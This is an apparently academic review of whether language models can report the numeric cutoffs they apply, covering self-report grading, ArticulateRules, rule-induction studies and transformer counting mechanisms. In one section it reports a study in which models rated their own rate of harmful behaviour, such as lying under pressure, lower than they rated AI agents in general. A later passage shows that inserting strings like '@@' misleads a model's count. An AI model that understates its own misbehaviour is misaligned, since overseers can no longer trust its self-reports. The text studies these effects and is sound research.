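The reply "a lot of vowels" gives no cutoff to compare with the curve, and a grader shouldn't invent one. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) handles vague replies sensibly by using a second model as a judge to extract exactly one claim from each reply. The judge picks the most specific claim it can find, uses only what the reply contains, and returns "NONE" only if no prediction is recoverable. By that standard, "a lot of vowels" is a claim because it names a quantity and a direction. For numeric rules, the judge could fill in fields for quantity, direction and number, leaving the number empty for this reply. The judge in that study is shown the true behaviour and instructed not to copy from the examples of it. For a cutoff, it would be safer not to show the judge the true number, because it could easily turn "a lot"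 into "more than four".

Measuring agreement doesn't solve the problem, because a paraphrase scores almost as well as a wrong number. A reader who learns from the paraphrase only that more vowels means Yes, and picks one of the nine limits from "more than zero" to "more than eight" at random, will on average predict 77% of the model's answers in the worked example. A reader given the wrong limit, "more than six", will predict 80%.

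A grader also shouldn't simply drop the replies without a number, because the results should show both how often the model states a cutoff and how often that cutoff is correct. If a model gives a number in 30 of 100 replies, always correctly, and writes "a lot of vowels" in the other 70, its stated cutoffs are 100% accurate, but it stated one in only 30% of replies.

A researcher can still measure the vagueness of a phrase like "a lot of vowels" by giving it to fresh copies of the model and fitting a response curve to their answers. Here c is the count at which "a lot" begins for the copies, and s measures how vague the phrase is to them. A c of 8 would mean that the paraphrase, though true, misleads readers of this kind. It would not show that the original model used the phrase to mean a cutoff of eight.

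### Ruling out a guess

A correct number may still be a guess, so the researcher should ask the model the same question before training, or without the examples if they are in the prompt. In one lookup-table task, a model could guess the rule before training. If the untrained model already answers "more than five" 40% of the time, a trained model that does so 45% of the time has learned little about reporting its cutoff, even if five is right. A stronger check is to train copies on different limits, such as three, five, seven and eleven, and see whether the stated number changes with the cutoff each copy uses, since the same guess from every copy could be right for only one of them.

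Asking the model for its cutoff repeatedly shows whether its answer is stable, and the researcher should report the full spread of answers. But a stable answer may just be a number the model tends to give whatever cutoff it uses, and repetition alone won't reveal that.

The third control is another model's guess. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises two relevant earlier results. Binder and colleagues fine-tuned models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. These models did better than other models fine-tuned to predict the same behaviour, which suggests that a model has some information about itself that other models lack. Laine and colleagues asked models which of two equally applicable rules they would use, and every model they tested did only slightly better than chance. The second task is closer to stating a cutoff when the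 examples fit several possible cutoffs.

### Answers that fit other models too

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested other models' guesses on a much larger scale. They used 12 model set-ups from six labs and nine evaluations of behaviour, including lying under pressure, breaking a policy and caving in to a user's objections. Each evaluation measured how often a model showed the behaviour under different conditions. The test of caving in, for example, measured how often the model gave up a correct answer in each exam subject when the user pushed back. The researchers then collected predictions of these rates from various sources and correlated them with the measured rates. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match in pattern, and 0 means no relation.

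| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, choosing between two situations | 0.22 |
| The model, given its measured rates under other conditions | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, given the same record | 0.28 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, given the exact questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
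| Other models' predictions about themselves, averaged, given the exact questions | 0.35 |

The last figure makes the other models look slightly better than they should, because averaging several predictions removes some of their noise. A fairer comparison takes each model's predictions and correlates them with its own behaviour (0.27) and with the behaviour of each other model (0.25). A model's description of itself therefore fitted other models almost as well as it fitted the model itself. The models gave consistent predictions when asked again, which rules out noisy answers as the explanation. Frontier models did no better at describing themselves than smaller ones, although the uncertainty was too large to exclude a small improvement.

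After Blandfort and Pawar allowed for how other models behave on average, predictions from the exact questions still correlated weakly (0.12) with the model's own rates. They caution that this could be skill at reading the questions rather than self-knowledge.

None of the nine evaluations involves a learned cutoff. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation in their capability test is specific to a model, compared with as much as 97% in the tests of agents' compliance with policies. Self-knowledge adds little when all models behave alike. A counting rule shown through examples in the prompt is like the capability test, because another model can infer the same limit from those examples. If both models state the same number, the examples are enough to explain the match. A limit learned through fine-tuning, with no examples left in the prompt, is a better test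 of self-knowledge because another model can only guess it.

In the study, asking models to choose between two situations worked better than asking them to state a rate. Blandfort and Pawar think this is partly because the model doesn't have to admit to bad behaviour. When the behaviour was harmful, models put their own rate 0.15 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than the rate they gave for AI agents in general. Multiple choice may therefore help less with a limit of four vowels, which is harmless to admit, than with the income limit a lender's model applies, which could look bad.

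Blandfort and Pawar disagree with Binder and colleagues about what a fair outside guess is, and argue that the measured behaviour of other models is a tougher standard than a model trained to imitate the target. The two studies also tested different kinds of prediction. Binder's models predicted properties of a single response, while Blandfort and Pawar's predicted rates over many. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model computes a property of a single response while producing it, whereas a rate is a pattern across responses that isn't present in any one of them. A cutoff could be of either kind. If the model compares a count with a limit each time it labels a text, the limit may be present in its activations and available to report. If it sorts texts by their resemblance to examples, the cutoff exists only in the curve a researcher draws from many of its labels.

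Training a model to report its cutoff may also move the cutoff. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour, and the models got better at predicting that behaviour. But the training also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the models had acted before it. A researcher who tries this with a counting rule has to measure the response curve again after training and compare the stated number with the new cutoff.

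## Stating rules learned from labelled examples

The closest published test of a stated cutoff is one of the 29 rule types in ArticulateRules, a dataset that Sherburn and colleagues built to compare how models sort texts with how they describe the sorting. Under this rule, a text is labelled True if it contains a given word at least k times. The word and k change from problem to problem, so one problem might require "bat" at least three times and the next "oh" at least twice.

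Sherburn and colleagues did most of the work by June 2023 with GPT-3 and GPT-4, so their scores are out of date, but the design is still useful. Each prompt describes the pattern as very simple and explainable in plain English, then lists labelled five-word texts. For the "bat" rule, "bat river bat stone bat" would be True and "bat cloud paper bat green" would be False. The model then labels a new text, chooses between two descriptions of the rule, or writes a description itself.

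The dataset also alters text in 15 ways, including changing a word's case, swapping in a synonym, putting a space inside a word and adding an instruction such as "Label this as True". Some of these alterations matter more for counting rules than for other rules. In one published example, the rule requires "extremely" or "scripts", and a text containing "scr ipts" is labelled False, so a word broken by a space no longer counts. If a space breaks one "bat" in a text with three, the count drops to two and the label flips.

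### The counting rule in fine-tuned GPT-3

Without fine-tuning, GPT-3 labelled more than 90% of texts correctly for only 5 of the 29 rule types. Sherburn and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it on 300 ordinary sorting problems and then on 500 problems with altered texts. This taught the model to solve problems of this kind, not to follow one particular rule, so it still had to work out the word and the value of k from the 32 labelled examples in each prompt.

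| "Contains the word W at least k times" | Correct |
|---|---|
| Labelling, before fine-tuning | 90.0% |
| Labelling, after the 300 ordinary problems | 93.3% |
| Labelling ordinary texts, after all 800 problems | 96.7% |
| Labelling altered texts, after all 800 problems | 96.7% |
| Choosing between two descriptions | 77.3% |
| Choosing, after practice with other rule types | 97.0% |
| Writing a description | 0% |
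| Writing, after practice with other rule types | 0% |

The model's near-perfect labelling scores are weaker evidence than they seem that it applies a rule it can never state.

Sherburn and colleagues tested descriptions for only ten rule types. They write that they kept the ten on which the model scored 100% after the 300 ordinary problems, because a model that has learned a rule should make no mistakes on ordinary texts. But in their results the counting rule scored 93.3%, and they left out two rules with higher scores, "contains a digit" (100%) and "repeats the word W" (96.7%). The counting rule's shortfall is small (the reported error margin fits 28 correct labels out of 30), but by their criterion it should not have been in the test.

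The later score of 96.7% fits 29 correct answers out of 30. A model that always used a cutoff one too low would mislabel only the texts in which the word appears exactly k − 1 times. If one test text in six was like that, the model would get about five of the 30 wrong, and the chance of its getting no more than one wrong would be about 3%. If only one text in thirty was like that, the chance would be about 74%. Sherburn and colleagues don't break the scores down by count, but their printed prompts for "repeats the word W" include several False texts in which the word appears once. Near misses were therefore probably not rare in the counting rule either, so it is unlikely that the model always used a cutoff one too low.

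The 96.7% on altered texts has a different weakness, because the model's training included every kind of alteration in the test. To test it on new kinds, Sherburn and colleagues started again from the model trained on the 300 ordinary problems and retrained it three times, each time leaving out one kind of alteration and testing on that one. Accuracy on the counting rule was 100% when the new alteration was an embedded instruction, 78.6% when it was Markdown styling (asterisks around a word) and 71.4% when it was an inserted space. The error margins imply that each test had only 14 texts, with 11 and 10 correct in the last two, so the true rates for those two could be anywhere from about half to nine in ten.

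These mistakes need not involve the cutoff. A model that counts "ba t" as "bat" may still require three occurrences, but the rule "contains 'bat' at least 3 times" would then mispredict some of its answers. Sherburn and colleagues suggest that it is reasonable to expect a model to state the intended rule if its accuracy is at least 90% on kinds of alteration it hasn't seen. Accuracy on the counting rule was below 90% for two of the three kinds.

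### Choosing a description, then writing one

A score of 77.3% on a choice between two descriptions is well above the 50% expected from guessing. However, in the published examples, the wrong description is a different type of rule from the right one, such as "starts with the word 'lizard'" against "contains the word 'lizard'". None offers a choice between "at least 2 times" and "at least 3 times". If the counting problems followed the same pattern, the model could pick the right description without knowing the threshold k.

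Results on the other rule types also suggest that wording influenced the choice. The model chose correctly only 8.3% of the time on "does not start with the word W" and 16.5% on "does not contain the word W". Random guessing would get about half right, so something must have drawn the model to the wrong description. Sherburn and colleagues warn that a model might pick whichever option most resembles the texts. That preference would favor a description that mentions a word repeated throughout the True texts. The improvement to 97.0% came from training on multiple-choice questions about other rule types, and it could reflect better reading of the options as much as better knowledge of the rule.

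The model doesn't have that help when it has to write a description. Before it had practised writing descriptions, it scored 0% on all ten rule types, including "starts with the word W". Its failure on the counting rule therefore can't be attributed to the number, because it also scored 0% on rules without numbers.

Sherburn and colleagues then trained the model on correct descriptions of nine rule types and tested it on the tenth. Its success rate rose above zero for three types: 40% for "contains the word W and the word W' in sorted order", 15% for "contains the word W and a digit", and 5% for "contains the word W". The counting rule stayed at 0%. The error margins on the 15% and 5% results are consistent with 20 test problems each. If the counting rule was also tested on 20 problems, its true success rate could still be as high as about 14%.

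These scores are also all-or-nothing. GPT-4 graded each description by deciding whether it meant the same as the correct one, and it agreed with human graders about 95% of the time. A description with the right word and quantity but a number that is off by one scores zero, as does "contains the word 'sharp' and a noun", which the model wrote for a rule about texts ending in "sharp". Sherburn and colleagues note that the model often named the right word but the wrong rule. They don't report how often it described the counting rule correctly except for the number, which would be the most relevant figure here.

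### What "repeats" implies

In one published example, the model stated the rule "contains the word 'throw' at least 3 times" as "Repeats the word 'throw' and contains the word 'throw'", the same sentence it produced for "bat". Read literally, this suggests a cutoff of two.

More likely, the sentence came from the model's training. The model was trained to describe nine types of rule, and one of the descriptions was "repeats the word W and contains the word W'". Putting "throw" in both places gives the model's answer, which would explain why the model wrote twice that the text contains "throw". The model could include a number in a description, since for another rule it wrote that "broke" is in position 4 of the input. But none of the nine descriptions it was trained on had a place for a minimum count, and "repeats" was the closest they came to "at least 3 times".

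Poor examples are a less convincing excuse. If no text in the prompt had contained exactly two "throw"s, a cutoff of two would have fitted the labels as well as three. But in their review by hand, Sherburn and colleagues found that the wrong descriptions contradicted the examples in the prompt. Unless the "throw" sentence was an exception, its prompt included a text with two "throw"s labelled False. They also solved some problems themselves and found that 16 examples, half of them True, were the fewest that let a person work out every rule type. The model had 32. (They knew the list of possible rules, though, which must have helped.)

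The published results can't settle whether the statement misdescribes the model's behavior or only the rule. That depends on how the model labels texts with exactly two "throw"s. If it labels them True, the statement is faithful to its behavior. A five-word text can contain "throw" only zero to five times, so a full response curve would need just six points.

Sherburn and colleagues tried two ways of improving the written descriptions, but only for the rule "contains the word W". Training on more varied wording raised the score from 5% to 15%, a difference within the margin of error, and adding hand-written reasoning before each description left it at 5%. They also suggest an untested explanation for why the model failed before it had practised. Fine-tuning on labels may only add a step at the end that turns the model's final activations into True or False, and the model may have no way of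 describing that step.

### GPT-4 and the missing count

GPT-4 did far better, but on a different test. Sherburn and colleagues prompted it with 64 examples, half of them altered, without fine-tuning it, and looked at the three rule types it labelled best. It correctly labelled 100% of the ordinary texts and 93% of the altered ones, always chose the right description, and wrote a correct one 72% of the time. Untuned GPT-3, tested on its own three best rule types, did so 7% of the time.

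The 72% is an average over three rule types selected because they were easy for GPT-4 to apply, so it isn't an estimate for counting rules. Accuracy may also differ widely among the three. GPT-4 described one rule type correctly every time, and if that type was one of the three, the other two averaged only about 58%.

*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* tested models on 112 rules about coloured shapes described in words, such as "medium blue rectangle". Of the models tested, GPT-4 was the one whose stated rules nearly always agreed with its own labels. Before labelling each set of one to five shapes, it stated its rule afresh, with the correct labels for earlier sets in the prompt. Agreement was 96.3% on the 34 rules that need only "and", "or" and "not", and about the same on the more complex rules. By comparison, a simulated Bayesian learner's single most probable rule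 matched the learner's own labels only about 90% of the time, because the learner has some random error built in.

GPT-4 found the true rule much less often. By the last set, it had stated the true rule or an equivalent for 44.1% of the 34 simpler rules and none of the 78 complex ones.

Some of the complex rules involve a count. Under "unique blue object", a shape is True if it is the only blue shape in its set. GPT-4's final statement was "small blue (rectangle or triangle)", which replaced the count with conditions on size and shape. The statement still fitted 82% of the labels, partly because both rules label every shape that isn't blue False. For "the unique object that is a blue circle", GPT-4 wrote "small blue circle", which fitted 98%. Of the statements that the researchers checked for the complex rules, only 4.4% related a shape to the rest of its set, and none of those was correct.

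These statements describe the true rule badly, but they apparently describe how GPT-4 labelled the examples, since its labels nearly always matched them. So GPT-4 doesn't seem to have been using a count that it failed to report.

GPT-4 labelled shapes less accurately when it had to state its rule first. On the complex rules, its accuracy in the final quarter of the task fell from 73.7% when it only labelled shapes to 68.7% when it also stated a rule. On the simpler rules, it fell from 98.7% to 93.4%. Having to write down a rule may have made GPT-4 follow a cruder one than it would otherwise have used. If so, its stated rules might not fully describe how it labels shapes when it doesn't have to state a rule. Differences between the prompts could also explain the drop.

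The study also included two rules close to "most", one based on whether a shape has the majority colour in its set and the other on whether it has the minority colour. Those tests used Google's small Gemma model and covered only labelling, so there are no statements of the rules to check.

### Adding up hidden numbers

Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on rules with hidden numbers. In their text-based game, Hero's Journey, the player must defeat a guardian with a weapon of the right size, which depends on the guardian's class and role. A ranger adds 2 to the size, a merchant 1 and a captain 0, while a prophet adds 2, a berserker 1 and a chirurgeon 0, so a guardian who is a ranger and a berserker requires a weapon of size 3. The player sees past games covering six of the nine combinations and has to work out the other three. In another version, the player must perform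 a ritual one to three times before buying the weapon, depending on the guardian's class and role.

Neither game has a yes/no limit, so these aren't numeric rules in the strict sense. But the player does have to infer numbers that nobody states, and Zheng and colleagues measured acting on the rule and stating it separately. The score for acting is the share of games won multiplied by an efficiency score:

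efficiency = (n/t − 1) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of options and t is the number of attempts the player needed. Winning at the first attempt scores 1 and winning at the last scores 0. For the stating score, the model is given the same past games and describes the rule. Another model marks the description 0, 1 or 2, and the table shows this mark rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Player | Weapon size: acting | Weapon size: stating | Rituals: acting | Rituals: stating |
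|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| Olmo3.1-32B | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Seven people, average | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Options tried in random order | 0.32 | n/a | 0.42 | n/a |

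The last row is calculated from the formula, not measured. A player who tries the three possible numbers of rituals in random order is equally likely to win on the first, second or third attempt. The efficiencies for those attempts are 1, 0.25 and 0, which average 0.42. With five weapon sizes, the average is 0.32.

No model did much better than random guessing on the ritual rule. Llama-4-Maverick scored 0.42 for acting on the rule, which is what guessing would produce, and 0 for stating it, so its scores don't show that it could use the rule without being able to describe it. Zheng and colleagues suspect that models with high acting scores and near-zero stating scores are succeeding without the rule, and suggest that they copy answers from the past games.

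The best evidence of a real gap comes from GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, on the weapon-size rule. It acted far better than chance and better than the people did, but stated the rule less well than they did. The difference in acting scores somewhat overstates its advantage, because people lost points by mistyping names and trying things out. GPT-5.4-mini showed the opposite pattern on the ritual rule, describing it partly correctly on average but doing no better than guessing when it had to act. Carrying out the steps seems to have been part of the difficulty. Across the four games in which the rule determines the steps, its score was 0.27 higher when it could simply say what to do.

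The scores for stating rules overstate how well models can report numbers. Zheng and colleagues asked for a rule precise enough to predict new cases, but the reference answers used for marking describe only the rule's structure. A qualitative paraphrase such as "Class and role each add a fixed number of rituals" could therefore earn full marks without saying that a merchant adds two. The models still averaged less than half marks on both rules. The ritual scores may, however, be too low. In the only prompt printed for this task, the model has to name the item each entity needs, but the right answer for the ritual rule is a number of rituals. If the researchers used that prompt unchanged, its wording could have caused some of the zeros.

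A model that reasons at length before answering might do better, but this experiment limited outputs to 512 tokens and required the models to give their descriptions without any other text. Zheng and colleagues also tested methods that make a model write down a hypothesis before it acts. One method, IDEA, also has the model revise its hypothesis after each failure, and it raised GPT-5.4-mini's acting score on the weapon-size rule from 0.65 to 0.82. Another has the model list several hypotheses and check them against the past games, and it raised Qwen3.5-27B's score from 0.22 to 0.41. Neither method clearly helped on the ritual rule, where three of the four scores fell and the fourth, Qwen3.5-27B's with IDEA, rose only from 0.41 to 0.43. The researchers measured only whether the methods improved acting, so it is unknown whether the models also stated the hidden numbers more accurately.

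### People misstate rules too

The coloured-shape rules came from an earlier experiment with people, who were also asked to describe the rules they were using. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* reports the experimenters' remark that these descriptions were generally much less specific than the rules people seemed to be applying. This seems to be the human version of a qualitative paraphrase, but the experimenters didn't analyse the descriptions, so the size of the gap is unknown.

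In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 200 people learn to predict how a simulated AI sorts curves into two classes. Each curve came with a highlighted region, and the class depended on whether the curve had a peak or a valley at a particular place. People made 20 predictions with feedback and 20 without, then described the pattern they thought the AI was using. Only 37 of the 200 mentioned peaks or valleys. Some participants had misleading highlights, but even among the 51 whose highlights were fully accurate, only 14 gave a correct description.

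Most of these failures probably weren't misstatements. The 51 people with accurate highlights predicted 69% of decisions correctly on average, compared with 50% for guessing, and their scores formed two clusters, one high and one near chance. People in the lower cluster had little to describe. But Baer and colleagues also found people who predicted the AI's decisions accurately and then described the wrong pattern, even though the rule contained no number and any description that mentioned peaks or valleys counted as correct.

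In Hero's Journey, people who couldn't state a rule usually couldn't act on it efficiently. The correlation between scores for stating rules and scores for acting on them was 0.85 for people and 0.54 for models. With only seven people, each playing one version of each game, the difference is suggestive at best.

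## How language models count and compare a count with a limit

To apply the rule "more than four vowels" to "banana bread", a model has to get a total of five from two or three tokens, then turn that total into a Yes. It can do both without producing a number word, so a correct answer doesn't mean that the model represents the limit of four in a form it could report.

### From tokens to a total

The model has to supply each token's vowel count from what it learned in training. If the tokeniser splits "banana bread" into "banana" and "bread", the counts are 3 and 2. If it splits the phrase into "ban", "ana" and "bread", the counts are 1, 2 and 2, which give the same total.

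A mistake about one token causes systematic errors. A model that has learned that "bread" has one vowel will count four in "banana bread" and answer No every time, and it will undercount every other text that contains "bread". A researcher who pools many texts at each count will see only a shallower response curve. Sorting the errors by word would show where they come from.

Models do learn facts of this kind about spelling. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. For each length from 1 to 14 characters, they averaged the embeddings (the activations a model starts from for each token) of all tokens of that length. The averages formed a rough circle in the directions where they varied most. Length isn't the same as vowel count, but neither can be worked out from the token number.

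Strings of one repeated letter cause a further problem, because a tokeniser may encode "M", "MM" or "MMMM" as a single token. *Sequential Enumeration in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zorzi and Testolin, 2025) found that models generally counted repeated words more accurately than repeated letters when each word was one token.

Adding up the tokens is the job of attention, the mechanism that lets a model combine information from different positions. A model has many attention heads, and each computes a weighted average over the current token and those before it, with weights that add up to one. If token i has vᵢ vowels and a head weights all n tokens equally, its output is

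(v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

This average is the number of vowels per token. It is 2.5 for both "banana bread" and "banana bread banana bread", although the first has five vowels and the second has ten. Later parts of the model have to combine the average with the length of the text to get the count.

A yes/no rule allows a shortcut. Many models put a special marker at the start of every text. If the marker contributes −4.5 to the average and each other token contributes its vowels, the head's output is

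(number of vowels − 4.5) / (n + 1)

This is above zero exactly when the text has more than four vowels, so the model can apply the rule without working out the count. "Pear tree" and "banana bread", at two tokens each, give −0.17 and +0.17. A text of 99 tokens with five vowels, most of it digits and punctuation, gives only +0.005, so a small error in the calculation could flip the answer. This design is idealised, since real heads rarely weight all tokens equally, but the same limit is harder to apply to longer texts with any method that relies on averages.

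### When exact counting is possible

The rule that Sherburn and colleagues tested, "contains the word W at least k times", is harder in one respect because W changes from prompt to prompt, so the model can't learn in advance which tokens to count. A model could solve this by giving every token in the vocabulary its own direction in the activations. The average activation over a text would then have a separate component for each token, and the model could read off the one for W.

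Hou and colleagues summarise a 2024 theoretical analysis by Yehudai and colleagues, which concluded that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can count reliably only if their embeddings have more dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens. With fewer dimensions, the directions that represent different tokens overlap, so each occurrence of one token adds a little to the counts of others. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B has only 8,192 dimensions for a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. The overlap should hardly matter in a five-word text, which has few other tokens to interfere.

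Hou and colleagues object that the experiments behind this analysis varied the number of distinct tokens and the text length together. In their own tests on strings of one repeated word, errors still grew with length, so overlap between tokens can't be the whole explanation. They also cite a 2023 argument that the errors come from the steps in which a transformer rescales its activations and attention weights, since rescaling can erase the difference between a large total and a small one.

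None of this older theory gives a limit for a particular model, so researchers have to measure it. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, point out that deployed models differ from the idealised ones in training and architecture, and that no theoretical result predicts or forbids exact counting at any given length.

### How a model tells that a line is full

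The most detailed account of a model comparing a count with a limit concerns line breaks. Many documents in training data have a fixed maximum line width, so to predict the next token the model must work out whether another word fits. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' examples, the limit is 50 characters and the current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more with its space and full stop, so Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts a line break. If the atomic number in the text is changed to 50, the next word is "tin", which fits, and the model writes it.

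The text doesn't state the limit, so the model has to infer it from earlier lines, much as it would infer a cutoff from labelled examples. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate their test texts with the Gettysburg Address, wrapped at 40 characters. The first line has 34 characters, and the next word would have brought it to 42, so the limit is somewhere from 34 to 41. The second line has exactly 40, so the limit must be 40 or 41. The fourth has 37, and the next word, "men", would have brought it to 41, so the limit must be 40.

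Gurnee and colleagues didn't establish whether the model fully draws this inference. They suggest it might estimate the limit from the length of the longest line so far, which gives the right answer here, or from a moving average of recent line lengths. A plain average of the first four lines is 37.5, so a model that relied on it would break some lines too early. In tests with limits from 15 to 150 characters, Claude 3.5 Haiku adapted to every limit and predicted breaks in the right places with high probability by the third line.

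The model first estimates the count. In the first layer, each of the important heads attends only to the last line break for a certain number of tokens, then spreads its attention over the tokens that follow. The amount of attention still on the break shows roughly how many tokens have passed, and the head converts this into characters at about four per token. Suppose a head attends only to the break for 4 tokens and can then spread its attention over 8 more. It contributes an estimate of 16 characters while it attends to the break and 48 once the break is out of reach. It also adjusts the estimate up or down for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. The combined output of five such heads predicts the true count with an R² of 0.93 (1 would be perfect), and adding second-layer heads raises this to 0.97.

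If models count vowels in a similar way, they start from the number of tokens and correct for tokens with unusually many or few vowels. If that correction is imperfect, the count would still depend partly on the text's length. Neither "more vowels" nor "longer texts" would then fully describe what the model does, and a researcher would see the model apply different cutoffs to short and long texts.

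### Why the count lies on a curve

Claude 3.5 Haiku represents character counts along a curve, although a linear probe trained to predict the count also did very well (R² = 0.985). When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations at each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting path, similar to a helix, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. Ten features, which are patterns of activation isolated with a separate tool, each respond to one range of counts. For example, one is active at about 35 to 55 characters and another at about 45 to 65. The ranges get wider as the count rises, which fits Cacioli's finding that models need a larger difference to tell larger quantities apart.

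A curve makes it much easier to compare two quantities. An attention head decides where to attend by multiplying matching components of two sets of activations and adding up the products. If the count i and the line width k were single numbers on a line, this would give i × k, which is 2,100 for 42 characters in a 50-character line and also for 50 characters in a 42-character line. Now put both quantities on a circle, so that each extra character turns them by an angle θ. The result becomes

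cos(θ(k − i))

which depends only on the difference between them. If the head also turns the count forward by ε characters, the result is cos(θ(k − i − ε)), and it peaks when exactly ε characters remain. With ε = 8, the head responds most strongly at 42 out of 50, and equally at 72 out of 80. (The real path is more complicated than a circle, but the principle is the same.)

Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this. In the model's ordinary activations, the directions for count and width are only weakly aligned (similarity at most about 0.25). Inside one of these heads, the similarity is close to 1 when the count is slightly below the width, so the head attends to the previous line break when the line is nearly full. One such head isn't enough, because its output is nearly the same with 5 characters left as with 17. The model therefore combines several heads that peak at different distances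 from the end of the line.

Finally, the model compares the remaining space r with the length w of the next word. Near the end of the network, it represents the two quantities in almost perpendicular directions. The word fits if r − w is at least zero, and this arrangement lets a plane separate the combinations that fit from those that don't. A plane fitted to average activations gave an AUC of 0.91 on real text, meaning that 91% of the time it ranked a randomly chosen place with a line break above a randomly chosen place without one. The errors include cases where the model predicted a different word from the one that followed.

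The researchers also checked that the model uses these representations, which a probe alone could not have established. They replaced the part of the activations that encodes the count with the average for a different count, and the prediction of a line break changed accordingly. Removing the count directions damaged predictions of line breaks but left other predictions almost intact.

The researchers then used what they had learned to mislead the model. Some heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attend to "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes. The model had initially given a line break in the aluminum text a 79% probability, but inserting "@@" without changing the line's length disrupted that prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had a moderate effect on the prediction, and those that severely disrupted it came mostly from code.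 Inserting characters also misled the model when they asked it directly which of two lines was shorter. Irrelevant characters could therefore make a model applying a numeric rule answer as if the cutoff had moved, even though the error is in the count.

Models see an enormous number of wrapped lines in training, and the researchers chose to study line-break prediction because models do it well. Models have no comparable training in sorting labelled texts by a made-up limit on vowels, so they may have to apply that limit with much cruder methods.

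### The same curve in open models

Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, looked for the same structure in models with public weights. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and checked whether each model predicted a line break where one was due. They reported probe results from the layer where a linear probe best predicted the character count.

| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best probe (R²) | Layer |
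|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 11 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 5 |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.744 | 3 |

OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 models predicted only 12.3–19.7% of the breaks, and the probe of a GPT-2 model reached an R² of 0.363. The largest GPT-2 did far worse than the much smaller Pythia-410m. Sinii and Balagansky attribute the difference mainly to training data.

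The count is about equally readable in the two Pythia models, yet one predicts far more breaks than the other, so a readable count doesn't guarantee that a model uses it well. Google's Gemma-3 models predicted 63.9–75.1% of breaks, even though a linear probe for the count reached only 0.491 on the 4B model. A linear probe fits a straight line, so it can miss part of a count that lies on a curve.

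The averages for each count again formed a smooth, helix-like path in the stronger models, and three dimensions captured at least 93.9% of the variation. The best layer was never one of the first two, whereas in Claude 3.5 Haiku the count was already very clear after the second layer.

This replicates the curve but not the comparison with the limit. Every line had the same maximum width, so a model at character 145 always had five characters left, and a probe trained on these texts can't separate the count from the remaining space. Sinii and Balagansky didn't alter any activations, so they don't know whether the models use the curve. Because their accuracy score covers only places where a break was due, a model could break lines too often without lowering its score.

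### A limit without a number

Applying a fixed limit takes even less machinery than the line-break task. A model chooses between Yes and No by giving each a score, which is a weighted sum of its final activations. The difference between the scores, Δ, is therefore also a weighted sum. If no other answer is likely, the probability of Yes is

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ))

Suppose the activations contain an accurate vowel count q, and the weights turn it into Δ = 2q − 9. If the software samples the answers, this gives the response curve from the earlier worked example, with a cutoff of 4.5 and a width of 0.5. The cutoff is 9 divided by 2, and the value 4.5 appears nowhere in the calculation. Δ = 4q − 18 has the same cutoff but a steeper curve. To report its limit, a model would have to do this division or infer the limit from its own answers.

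In the same formula, the cutoff can move for reasons unrelated to counting. If rewording the prompt makes the model more likely to answer No and lowers Δ by 2 for every text, Δ becomes 2q − 11 and the cutoff rises to 5.5. The model counts as well as before, but it may still describe its rule as "more than four vowels", which is now off by one.

The source of the 9 depends on how the model learned the rule. Fine-tuning can build it into the weights as a constant. If the model learns the rule from examples in the prompt, it has to derive the limit each time and compare it with the count, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does with the line width. The limit is then present in the activations in some form, which might make it easier for the model to report, though the line-break experiments didn't test whether the model could state the width.

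### Where exact counting breaks down

All of this assumes a reasonably accurate count. Dai and Fan measured how far models can count by asking them for the number of items in strings such as "a, a, a, a". They tested every length in increasing order, starting from one, and defined a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it gives the exact answer more often than not. They found that length by fitting two accuracy rates to the results, one above 50% before it and one below 50% after it.

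Tests covered 205 models, many with reasoning both on and off. In every measurement that produced a clear boundary, the model lost count beyond some number of items, its capacity. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Accuracy typically fell from above 80% to below 20% over a range one-tenth the size of the model's capacity. Claude Fable 5, for example, made only a few isolated mistakes up to 317 items and then failed almost completely.

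Past the boundary, some answers were off by a fixed amount. Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 short in 32 of its 47 errors. Other answers were round numbers that had little to do with the true count. Dai and Fan give an example in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, an earlier version of the study with 126 model variants. Google's Gemma 3 27B made its first error at 27 items, then repeatedly answered 60, and later 100.

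Guessing a word count could shift a cutoff a long way. If the rule is "more than 47 words" and a model guesses 50 for every text with 40 to 60 words, it will answer Yes from 40 words on, eight words too early. A wrong guess can also be harmless, as when a model applying the same rule guesses 500 words for a 300-word text and still answers correctly.

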